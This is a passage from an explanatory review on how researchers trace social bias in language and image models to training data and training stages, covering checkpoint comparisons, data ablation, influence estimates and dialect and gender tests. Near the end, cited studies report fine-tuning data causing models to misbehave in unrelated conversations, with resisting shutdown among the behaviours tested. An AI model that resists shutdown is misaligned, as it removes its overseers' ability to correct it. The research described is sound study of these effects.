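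These results conflict with those of Steed and colleagues less than they seem to. The debiasing algorithm Steed and colleagues used edited the model's word representations, whereas Jin and colleagues added an intermediate stage, a form of fine-tuning, that trained the model to handle group names differently in a task close to its final one.

Chat models give stronger signs of transfer. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, measured how much more often a model links each of 40 occupations to a male pronoun than to a female one. They compared two base models, which had only been through pretraining, with versions that had learned to follow instructions:

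| Model | Average bias, base | Average bias, instruction-trained | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.9% | 34.1% | 0.99 |
| Falcon 40B | 30.9% | 29.5% | 0.98 |

Instruction training slightly reduced the bias but left its pattern nearly intact. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompt also left the pattern largely unchanged, and no debiasing prompt tested worked consistently across models. The result for instruction training resembles what Gadhia and colleagues found in OLMo 3's stories, where occupational stereotypes persisted while the overall share of women rose.

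The correlations may be higher partly because Sivakumar and colleagues used the same test at both stages, whereas Steed and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities with classification errors. Instruction training also covers many tasks, so it may contain little that would change a particular stereotype. But Sivakumar and colleagues did not measure how skewed the instruction data were. If those data contain the same stereotypes as the pretraining text, they could have preserved the bias, so the correlations do not prove that pretraining caused the final bias.

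### A bias that appeared after pretraining

Later training can also introduce a bias that the base model lacked. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked language models whether political claims were true and gave them a short profile of each claim's poster. In some comparisons, they changed only the poster's job, for example from accountant to line cook. The job gap is the difference in how strongly the model leans towards "false" for posters with lower-status and higher-status jobs. They measured it on a probit scale, where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when the model is near 50–50.

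Post-training increased the gap in two models, OLMo-2 32B (by 0.023) and Tülu-3 70B (by 0.021). Both used versions of Tülu-3, an openly published post-training procedure. Meta's own post-training of the same base model used for Tülu-3 70B changed the gap by only −0.002, so the difference must come from the post-training.

In a follow-up on 400 new claims, the OLMo-2 base model slightly favoured people in lower-status jobs (a gap of −0.009), while the final model was slightly biased against them (+0.014). The change appeared at the first stage of post-training, when the model learns from example conversations. A simple classifier could identify the job from the model's internal state almost perfectly at every stage, so the model had not become better at detecting it. AlDahoul and Zaki then shifted the internal state in the direction associated with lower-status jobs. In the deeper layers of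 the base model, this pushed the answer towards "true", but after post-training it pushed it towards "false".

The effect is under one percentage point. Post-training mostly removed the base model's leniency in the final true-or-false verdicts and did not produce a clear opposite bias. The increase in OLMo-2 also disappeared when the profile listed the occupation on a labelled card instead of in a natural biography.

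An audit of the example conversations would not have predicted the change. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 conversations and found lower-status jobs in only 0.43% of users' messages and almost no cases resembling the test. No single source of conversations paired lower-status jobs with replies that expressed doubt. Their more detailed search worked poorly on long conversations, so it may have missed the cause in those, or many small influences may have added up.

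### Three ways to find a change that isn't there

Three mistakes misled AlDahoul and Zaki earlier in the project. Anyone comparing checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) could make the same mistakes.

One approach was to rescale the results. Post-training made the models much better at telling true claims from false ones, so the team checked whether the job gap had grown more than this general improvement would explain. They multiplied the base model's gap by about 2.5, the improvement in one 7-billion-parameter model, and subtracted the result from the final gap. This gave an apparent job effect of +0.069, although the unadjusted change was only +0.011, and −0.007 on new claims. It follows from these figures that the gap went from about −0.039 to −0.028, so the model was lenient towards lower-status posters both before and after post-training. The larger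 effect appeared only because the base gap had been multiplied by 2.5. The same adjustment made it look as if training had removed a bias about national origin that had in fact grown.

Another was to ignore drift. Training changes how a model responds to almost everything, including details that can't matter. The profiles also contained a favourite colour, star sign, season and pet, and training shifted the models' responses to the colour by up to 0.029, as much as the job effect itself. The team therefore counted a change Δ in the job gap only if

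Δ − 1.96 √(SE² + σ²) > 0

where SE is the ordinary sampling error and σ is the typical drift on the irrelevant details. OLMo-2's result only just passed, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.044.

The third was to trust a test that did not work on the model. Of the 11 models and sizes the team tried, five failed basic checks, though all five had produced plausible-looking effects. Some could barely tell true claims from false ones. After training, one put at most 3% of its probability on the words "true" and "false", so any gap came from answers it would almost never give. Some also failed a positive control, which tested whether they doubted a poster more when two of the poster's earlier posts had been rated false.

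### Stated race and dialect

A test of a post-trained model can also miss a bias because training has changed only the behaviour that the test examines. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of measuring racial stereotypes. They measured overt bias by asking models directly about African Americans. For covert bias, they showed models a tweet in African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured the probability of words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as descriptions of the writer. One set paired 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect, so both versions had the same meaning.

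To see what training on people's judgements does, they compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives each model most associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes improved greatly, while the change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the covert change runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.55, so a moderate improvement is possible, though probably one smaller than the overt improvement. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out and train against openly racist text but do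 little about prejudice against a dialect, partly because fewer people are aware of it.

The covert bias also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's own words were the only evidence, eight model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of Standard American English.

In tests of newer models, stated identity and dialect still have different effects, but the direction of the difference varies. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B refused more requests when users said they were Black. The models almost never refused instructions in African American English, but their answers contained more negative material. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect prompts themselves with help from a language model, so the results may differ for real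 speakers. By contrast, Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026) found in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* that naming the dialect made stereotyping worse.

They also fine-tuned models to treat tweets the same way if they had the same meaning. This reduced the average bias when the models saw one tweet at a time, but not consistently when they saw both versions together. In contrast, racial differences disappeared in Vohra and Ravikiran's résumé tests when the models saw identical applications together. A tester checking whether later training has removed a bias should therefore include signals and formats that the corrective training did not cover.

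### Which checkpoints to test

The choice of checkpoints depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | What to test |
|---|---|
| Does the product treat people unequally? | The released model, with the instructions and filters that users get |
| Did later training change the bias? | The base model and the released model, on the same cases |
| At which stage did it change? | The checkpoint saved after each stage |
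| Did the change come from the base model or from the post-training? | Two models built from the same base with different post-training |

Usually only the developer can run all of these, unless the project publishes its checkpoints, as OLMo does. A customer can test the released model but can't tell from that alone where a bias arose. Results for one company's model are also weak evidence about another's. AlDahoul and Zaki ran their job test on seven commercial models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, and none was more suspicious of people in lower-status jobs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards them.

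A base model may not follow instructions, so testers usually give it worked examples and measure the probability it assigns to each possible answer. They have to use the same format for later checkpoints, or a change in format could look like a change in bias.

A skew in pretraining data is a good reason to test the released model when the later training data contain little about the attribute or have the same skew. Dialect is an attribute that later data can leave out. Haq and Saldías cite an audit that found African American Language in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major pretraining datasets, and Hofmann and colleagues report that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat African American Language and Standard American English equally. A pretraining skew is a weaker reason to test when the developer has fine-tuned the model on a large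 dataset for one narrow task. In that case, the tester should start with the skews in the fine-tuning dataset, then add a few tests for severe harms that the pretraining audit suggests.

Ramos and colleagues cite work by Wang and Russakovsky in which pretraining bias affected image models when the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased. The hospital's data are both, with only 1,000 skin images. It should test whether the rulers in its own images affect its classifier, and also whether any relevant skew in the pretraining photographs does, such as a shortage of dark skin. Even if an audit of those photographs finds no skew, the hospital still has to test the finished classifier, because later training can create a bias.

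## Retraining on changed data to find the cause

Finding which data produced a bias requires data ablation, in which developers retrain the model with the suspect data removed, rebalanced or edited. Comparing checkpoints can show only the stage of training at which the bias appeared.

### The steps of an ablation

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the link between rulers and malignant lesions in its 1,000 images taught its classifier to respond to rulers. It makes a changed copy of the training set and trains new models on it, keeping the architecture, settings and number of training steps the same. Because results vary with the random seed, it trains several models on each version. It then runs the same tests on all of them and calculates

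Effect = E[S(D)] − E[S(D′)]

Here D is the original data, D′ is the changed data, S is the test score of a model trained on a given dataset, and E is the average over random seeds.

The hospital can change the data in several ways:

| Training set | Images | Malignant lesions | Malignant with ruler | Benign with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 200 | 60% | 20% |
| All ruler images removed | 720 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
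| Rebalanced by removing 100 malignant images with rulers | 900 | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| Control: 100 malignant images removed at random | 900 | 100 | about 60% | 20% |
| Rulers digitally erased | 1,000 | 200 | 0% | 0% |

Removing every ruler image also removes 60% of the cancers, so the new models might behave differently only because they were trained on fewer cancers. Rebalancing has the same problem to a lesser degree. The random removal in the fourth row controls for this by leaving the same number of cancers but keeping their association with rulers.

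Say the score is the rise in the false-alarm rate when the hospital adds a ruler to images of benign lesions. With five models per dataset, the average rise is 12 percentage points for the original data, 10 for the data with random removal and 4 for the rebalanced data. The effect of breaking the association is 10 − 4 = 6 points. Comparing the rebalanced models with the original ones would give 8 points, but 2 of those come from having fewer cancers. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the effect is about 3 to 9 points.

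Random removal controls for the size of the dataset but not for its content. Rebalancing removes more of the suspicious-looking cancers than random removal does, because those are the lesions clinicians measure. Text datasets have a similar problem. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the block list used to filter C4 is known to remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language. A developer who used that list to test the effect of offensive text would also remove part of a dialect, and could not tell which of the two removals had changed the model. A better control would remove text with a similar mix of dialects and topics.

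Erasing the rulers keeps every lesion in the dataset, but it may leave smudges that the model can use as a new shortcut. The hospital could also erase similar patches from images without rulers, so that a smudge no longer indicates that a ruler had been there.

### How much results vary between training runs

Yahia and colleagues measured this variation in ten versions of the language model Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed. The bias score was the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype, so 50% meant no overall preference. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.21 percentage points on the CrowS-Pairs benchmark and 0.84 on StereoSet. The highest and lowest CrowS-Pairs scores were 3.94 points apart overall, but 19.44 points apart for stereotypes about physical appearance.

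With a standard deviation of 1.21, two models trained on identical data could easily differ by up to 3.4 points. Reliably detecting a true effect of 2 points would take six or seven models per dataset, and detecting an effect of 1 point would take more than 20.

These figures help interpret the team's other experiment, which compared 25 mixtures of pretraining data, with one final model trained on each. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. If these larger models vary between seeds about as much as Pythia 410M, the increase is barely outside the range expected by chance and the decrease is well within it.

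The team also removed individual sources from the Dolma 1.7 corpus. Removing Reddit moved the gender bias scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Every removal raised the physical appearance score on CrowS-Pairs, but this could be due to chance because all the comparisons used the same original model. If that model happened to score low, every other model would look worse beside it, and chance results like this are most likely in the physical appearance category.

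### Cheaper experiments in small models

Outsiders can rarely retrain a commercial model, even when they can download it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 27 releases whose developers published the weights but gave limited access to the data and code. None met the criteria for replicable training data or for access to the training code. All 14 releases in a more open group, which includes the OLMo models, met both criteria.

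The other obstacle is the amount of compute that retraining takes. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) proposes using "BabyLMs", small language models trained on about 100 million words. Pretraining one took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT. The paper measures bias by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

In one experiment, researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. This made the corpus about 59% larger, so they also trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. Both changes reduced the model's language ability by a similar amount, but adding swapped sentences clearly reduced bias, while duplication reduced it only slightly. The trend held across four random seeds.

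Trhlik and colleagues also removed the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful. This reduced bias significantly, and by more than removing the same number of non-toxic sentences did. They conclude that the toxicity itself was responsible.

Another of their results makes this less certain. When they had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping the meaning, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriter may have introduced its own biases. But toxic sentences may also mention women or ethnic minorities more often than random sentences do. If so, deleting them would remove stereotyped statements that a polite rewrite would preserve. Removing non-toxic sentences that mention the same groups would help distinguish these explanations.

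It is also unclear how far BabyLM results apply to larger models. Trhlik and colleagues applied several existing debiasing methods to BERT and to their low-cost BabyLM, and the resulting changes in bias and ability had a correlation of 0.98. This correlation is encouraging, but it is based on only a handful of methods, and the calculation uses the weights that maximize it. The methods also altered models that were already pretrained, so the comparison did not test changes to the pretraining data. The team recommends using BabyLMs to find promising ideas and then checking those ideas in larger models.

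Repeating only part of the training is another way to save money. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a saved checkpoint. Researchers choose test questions that show the behaviour, find related documents in the next batch of training data, edit those documents, and retrain from the checkpoint on the edited batch. To study gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned particular professions. They conclude that existing ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain a model's biases. A small effect is hard to interpret, because the checkpoint has already learned from the earlier, unedited data.

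### Estimating the effect without retraining

Ablating each document in a large corpus separately would take millions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. For a training example z and a test example z′, the usual score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on an example. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how the error would change if each of the model's internal numbers changed slightly. H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current numbers, which determines how far those numbers would move if z counted for less. A high score means that learning from z also reduces the error on z′. To study bias, researchers replace the error on z′ with a bias score.

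Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, used this approach on GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They defined a document's contribution as the model's bias when trained with the document minus its bias when trained without it. Their main test measured how much more closely male words were associated with science words than with arts words in a model trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles.

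To check the estimates, the researchers removed sets of documents and retrained with several seeds. The estimated and actual changes matched closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every setup. Across all setups, 38 of the 40 sets chosen for their estimated influence changed the bias significantly when removed, compared with 2 of the 36 random sets.

Removing 0.07% of the *Times* articles could reverse the measured gender bias. Many of the most influential articles contained "hers" or dealt with astronomy, and Brunet and colleagues found that rare words in the test were especially easy to shift. Removing a few articles could therefore change the test score while leaving most of the stereotyped associations in the corpus intact.

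Influence estimates are much less reliable for modern language models. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which it rarely does, and H is too large to calculate exactly. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested three approximations on models trained with up to 5.6 billion tokens. They first removed every sentence containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact and retrained, to find test items that the model could no longer answer. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences for those items contained the pattern or fact.

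For Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model, the best results ranged from 86% for phrases like "there are few cars" to 30% for reflexives like "himself". Results for facts reached at most 35%. A simple keyword search found the reflexives 100% of the time. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". They used only one seed, though influence estimates are known to vary between training runs.

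Repetition may be a particular problem for research on social bias, because a stereotype can appear in thousands of documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents contained each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of these documents that one common method found fell from about 90% to below 10%. The share found by another method fell from 70% to 45%.

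Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging over whole documents, which diluted the effect of the few words that stated the fact. The usual error measure also gives almost no weight to words the model already predicts confidently. Changing the error measure and counting only the highest-scoring words improved recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. These gains were measured on short invented facts, so they may not carry over to stereotypes, which are usually more diffuse.

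Even an accurate list of relevant documents may not predict what removing them would do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models. For now, developers can use the estimates to choose which data to remove, but they still have to retrain the model to confirm the effect.

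### How a bias can outlast its obvious carriers

Auditors often look for a stereotype by counting documents in which two words appear together, but this can miss influential documents. Some of the most influential articles in Brunet and colleagues' study contained none of the science or arts words used in the test, only synonyms. In a smaller corpus, removing the ten documents chosen by a method based on word counts reduced the bias by 4%, while removing the ten chosen by influence estimates reduced it by 40%.

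Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, examined the same problem in grammar. They set aside every sentence that filters had matched to a grammatical pattern and used influence estimates to find the 60,000 remaining sentences that most supported it. Retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 patterns in all five models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. The experiment tested grammar rather than social bias, but it shows that a model can learn a pattern partly from sentences that a filter for that pattern would leave in.

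Proxies can have the same effect in images. Suppose most of the hospital's ruler images came from one clinic, whose camera also darkens the corners. If the hospital erases the rulers and retrains, adding a ruler may no longer change the output, but the new model could still give that clinic's patients higher cancer scores because of the dark corners. The hospital should repeat both the ruler test and the subgroup test on the retrained model. It should also audit the edited data again to see which attributes still predict the diagnosis.

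### When the methods disagree

The methods can give different answers because they make different comparisons:

| Method | What the tester compares | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup test | One model's results for different groups of cases | Whether the model performs unequally | Whether the attribute itself causes the difference |
| Paired-input test | One model's outputs for inputs that differ in one feature | Whether the feature changes the output | How the model came to respond to it |
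| Data-to-model correlation | Skews in the data and in the outputs, across many concepts | Whether the two patterns match | Whether these data produced the pattern |
| Data ablation | Models trained on original and changed data | Whether changing these data changes the behaviour | Which property of the changed data mattered, and whether other data also contribute |

The ablation could have turned out differently. Adding a ruler might still have raised the original models' false alarms by 12 points, but raised them by 11 points for the rebalanced models and 12 for the random-removal control. The estimated effect of breaking the association would then be only 1 point, with an interval from about −2 to 4, and the hospital could conclude that the association accounts for at most a minor part of the ruler's effect. The paired-input result would still hold, so the classifier would remain unsafe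 to use on lesions with rulers.

One possible explanation is that the classifier learned to respond to rulers from the general photographs used in pretraining, which the hospital did not change. Pretraining similarly caused a bias to persist in Steed and colleagues' comment classifier. The hospital could test this by repeating the comparison without pretraining, although 1,000 images may be too few to train a useful model from scratch.

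The pasted ruler might also have an unfamiliar design. If so, adding that ruler to malignant and benign training images equally often should reduce the effect.

The audit may also have missed some rulers, such as those only partly in the frame. Or the dataset may contain two sources of the same association, either of which is enough to teach it. Removing either one alone would then change little, although removing both would eliminate the behaviour. If one ablation has no effect, that therefore does not prove that the removed data were harmless.

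The hospital can try to fix the problem without determining its cause, for example by training the model further on edited pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with preference models.

### Comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B

Researchers who can't afford an ablation sometimes compare existing models trained on different datasets. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared two CLIP models with the same architecture and 428 million parameters each. One was trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B-en, which has 2.32 billion captioned images. They gave both models 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, all showing people in the same grey T-shirt with a neutral expression. The models had to match each portrait to one of eight captions. One caption was "human being" and the others were offensive, including "criminal", "thief" and the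 names of apes.

| Measure | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that a hate-speech detector flagged | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| Portraits matched to "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women matched to "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men matched to "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects | 73.9% | 75.4% |

The model trained on more data was slightly better at recognising objects, so it would have scored higher on an ordinary accuracy test, but it was also far more likely to match Black people with "criminal".

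Because the architecture was held fixed, this is better evidence about the data than a correlation in a single model, but it does not show that the extra hateful captions caused the change. LAION-2B-en is more than five times as large, and its creators also lowered the filter's threshold for how well an image must fit its caption, from 0.30 to 0.28. The models' file names indicate that one also processed about 13 billion image–caption pairs in training, counting repeats, and the other about 32 billion.

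There was also only one model for each dataset, so the comparison can't show how much the results vary between training runs. OpenAI's CLIP model, trained on a different set of 400 million images, matched 13.4% of the portraits to "human being", so dataset size is not the only factor. The forced choice can also exaggerate small changes. If "criminal" moves from just behind another caption to just ahead of it for many similar portraits, the percentages change greatly. But the average score for "criminal" on Black men's portraits also rose, from 0.22 to 0.65, so the forced choice does not explain the whole increase.

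In an ablation, researchers would remove the flagged captions and their images from LAION-2B-en and retrain the model several times. As a control, they would also retrain after removing the same number of random pairs. Only 0.344% of the captions were flagged, so removing them would barely change the dataset's size, and a large drop in the "criminal" matches would be strong evidence that the flagged pairs contributed to them. To measure the effect of dataset size, researchers could train on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en for the same number of steps.

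### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

Developers can also keep the data unchanged and vary how much a model learns about an attribute. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, by Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), describes a method of this kind, called shortcut testing. It is useful when an attribute is partly relevant to the diagnosis, as age often is, because removing all information about it could make the model worse.

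The researchers gave a chest X-ray model a second task, predicting the patient's age. Rewarding good age predictions during training strengthened the model's encoding of age, and reversing that signal weakened it. They trained 125 models, using 25 strengths of the signal and five random seeds for each. To measure the encoding, they froze each model and trained a simple predictor of age on its internal representation. They then checked whether models that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age.

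They repeated the experiment on training sets in which they had strengthened or removed the association between age and fluid around the lungs. They also applied it to a skin model that recognises acne. A negative correlation below means that models with larger errors in predicting age, and therefore weaker encoding, tended to be fairer:

| Task and training data | Average age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between age error and unfairness | p-value |
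|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, stronger association | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid, association removed | about 0 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, original data | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The experiments on fluid changed both the models and their data, and the results agree. Strengthening the association made the models less fair, and how unfair they became depended on how strongly they encoded age. Removing the association made them fairer than the original models, with no loss of accuracy. The strength of the encoding alone did not reliably predict unfairness. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, the average disparity per decade of age was 47% with the stronger association and 1.6% without it.

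Acne had the largest age gap. The skin model encoded age strongly and missed more cases in older patients. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, because making the model encode age more weakly did not reliably make it fairer. Without that result, a tester would probably have blamed a shortcut.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the p-values make it look more secure than it is. The correlation for acne (−0.18) is almost as strong as the one they accepted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data (−0.22), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The method also tests only whether a relationship exists, not how much of the unfairness it explains. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training set may contain too few of them. A developer could investigate by retraining with added images of older patients with acne and,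 as a control, retraining separately with the same number of added images of younger patients.

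## Biases that audit-based tests miss

An audit can compare only attributes that someone recorded or that a program can infer. Comparing the patients' ages and sexes, for example, would not have revealed the chest drains in ChestX-ray14.

Suppose some of the hospital's patients live far away and send in photographs taken on their own phones. These photographs make up 5% of the malignant images. The model detects 60% of the cancers in the phone photographs and 90% in the rest, so its overall detection rate is 88.5%, which looks fine. If the records don't show who took each photograph, nobody can calculate the two rates separately.

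### Errors in inferred attributes

Inferring a missing attribute makes a subgroup test possible, but errors in the inference carry over into the test result. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 malignant lesions, 60 of them on dark skin. The model detects 90% of the lesions on light skin and 70% of those on dark skin. The hospital has no record of skin type, so it infers skin type with a classifier that is right 95% of the time for each group.

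The classifier correctly labels 57 of the 60 dark-skin images, but it also labels 47 of the 940 light-skin images as dark. Nearly half of the images labeled dark therefore show light skin, and the measured detection rate for that group is 79%. The measured gap in detection rates between the two groups is 11 points, but the true gap is 20. The hospital set 15 points as the difference that matters, so it might take no action.

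If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, then

measured gap = true gap × (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

where P₁ is the share of images labelled dark that really are dark (55% here) and P₂ is the matching share for light (99.7%). A tester who knows both can divide the measured gap by 0.55 to recover the true one, although this nearly doubles the width of the confidence interval too. The problem is worst for rare groups, because even a small error rate in the large group can swamp the small one.

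Errors in the skin tone labels may well be related to the model's mistakes in diagnosis. Dim lighting could make light skin look dark and also hide the lesion. The images wrongly labelled dark would then be unusually hard to diagnose, and the measured gap between light and dark skin could be larger than the true one. A better classifier is not always available, since people disagreed with each other about perceived race in LAION-400M almost as much as they disagreed with the automatic labels.

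### Gender preferences in neutral sentences

Even with complete records, a tester can miss biases because a model may be biased where its training data are neutral. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?* Their method, UnStereoEval, uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". Nothing else in these sentences suggests a gender, yet 22 of the 28 language models they tested favoured the version with "he".

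To find neutral words, they used the Pile, a public text collection on which developers had trained several of the models. They counted how often each word appeared within the same ten-word window as "he" or "she", and gave it a score:

δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

PMI is the co-occurrence measure that Yahia and colleagues also used. A positive score means the word leans towards "she", and a negative score means it leans towards "he". They scored each sentence by its most strongly gendered word and kept it only if that word's score was close enough to zero. The strictest limit in their main results was 0.65 in either direction.

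To create most of the sentences, Belem and colleagues picked 500 words with scores between −0.263 and 0.263, a range that includes "time", "good" and "work". They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing each word and a pronoun, then made a second version of each sentence with the other pronoun. They also used GPT-3.5 to check whether each version sounded natural, and discarded pairs that failed. Six computer scientists checked a sample of the remaining pairs and on average considered 97% of them neutral.

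At the 0.65 limit, the same word filter removed about three-quarters of Winobias, leaving 409 pairs, and more than half of Winogender, leaving 107. Both are older benchmarks about gender and occupations. The filter removed only 16% of the set of new sentences with about five words each, leaving 3,701.

A model counted as neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. According to the paper's summary, models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of pairs, though a few individual results fall outside that range. On the filtered Winogender pairs, for example, the smallest Pythia model was neutral on 3% and the smallest OPT model on 44%.

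The table gives results for some of the larger models after filtering. The "lean" is the percentage of pairs in which the model favoured "she" minus the percentage in which it favoured "he".

| Model | Neutral pairs, five-word sentences | Lean, five-word sentences | Lean, Winobias | Lean, Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 41% | +13 | −45 | −55 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38% | −27 | −65 | −42 |
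| Pythia 12B | 32% | +21 | −55 | −46 |
| OPT 6.7B | 29% | −51 | −62 | −46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21% | −52 | −63 | −54 |
| OLMo 7B | 17% | +48 | −72 | −67 |
| MPT 30B | 9% | +58 | −72 | −57 |

Every model leaned strongly towards "he" on the two older benchmarks, but several leaned towards "she" on the new sentences.

On the five-word sentences, filtering out gendered words changed how often each model was neutral by at most 1.33 points, which is unsurprising because the team had built that set from neutral words. On the older benchmarks most scores rose, by up to 6 points on Winobias and 12 on Winogender, so gendered words may explain some of the bias there. The Winogender figures are imprecise, though, because with 107 pairs a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The paper's standard errors for this set are about six times too small, apparently because the calculation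 used the number of five-word pairs instead.

### The threshold and the frequency of "he"

The way the test counts neutral pairs may explain part of the result. Suppose a model has no overall preference between the pronouns, but details of wording typically shift the odds by a factor of three, equally often in each direction. It would be neutral on only about 35% of pairs at the 1.65 threshold. A low neutral score can therefore reflect scattered small preferences that favour neither gender overall. GPT-J's results on the five-word sentences look somewhat like this, but MPT 30B favoured "she" far more often than "he".

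The word score also leaves out something important. Written out in counts N, it is

δ(w) = log [N(w, she) / N(w, he)] − log [N(she) / N(he)]

The second term subtracts the overall ratio of "she" to "he" in the corpus. If "he" is 1.6 times as common as "she", a word that scores zero still appears near "he" 1.6 times as often as near "she". That is about the ratio of male to female pronouns in C4, the web corpus that Díaz and colleagues examined. If the Pile is similar, a model that reproduced how often people write each pronoun would be almost exactly at the 1.65 threshold.

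If the wording typically shifted such a model's odds by a factor of two, the model would favour "he" in 48% of pairs and "she" in 8%, and be neutral on the other 44%. Its lean would be −40, not far from some of the results on Winobias and Winogender. A good part of the lean on those benchmarks could therefore come from the general frequency of "he", a skew in the data that the word score excludes by design.

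This can't be the whole explanation, because it would push every model towards "he" on every set, and Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile itself, favoured "she" on the five-word sentences. The pronoun's position may matter, since it is usually the first word in those sentences but comes about nine words in on the older benchmarks. If a model tends to start texts with "She", that alone would shift thousands of pairs towards "she". A tester could check this by subtracting the model's average preference on each set from every pair in it and counting the pairs that still differ.

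The filter also checks only the most gendered word in a sentence, so several slight leanings in the same direction can add up unnoticed. Fewer than half of the words in the vocabulary have a score, because the others never appeared near both pronouns. "Brad is known for his creativity" passed even a limit of 0.5, and only GPT-3.5's separate check removed it. Many of the 28 models had also been trained on collections other than the Pile, and the word associations in those collections may differ.

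Belem and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the sentences where models were biased. Neither model size nor removing duplicate documents from the training data had a consistent effect. Removing duplicates lowered one Pythia model's neutral score by 17 points and raised another's by 7. There was only one model of each kind, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain some of these changes.

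They conclude that bias does not come only from gendered words in the sentence. The evidence supports that, although it doesn't show that the bias came from somewhere other than the data. Testers should include neutral sentences in any test of gender stereotypes. If a model favours "he" by three to one for engineers and by two to one in neutral sentences, the word "engineer" multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Without the neutral sentences, a tester would attribute the whole preference to the occupation.

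### Training data with unexpected side effects

Language models can also learn behaviour that their training data never describe. *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on insecure code made models behave badly in unrelated conversations. In another case, training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. An auditor might have noticed the insecure code or the old names, but would have had little reason to test for those effects.

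Ye and colleagues collected 6,575 small datasets with side effects of this kind and tested whether experts could predict them. They gave machine-learning researchers a sample of 64 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers. For each dataset, the researchers chose which of eight behaviours it would cause, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions. Many datasets caused more than one of the behaviours, so a random choice would have been right half the time.

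| What counts as a correct prediction | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
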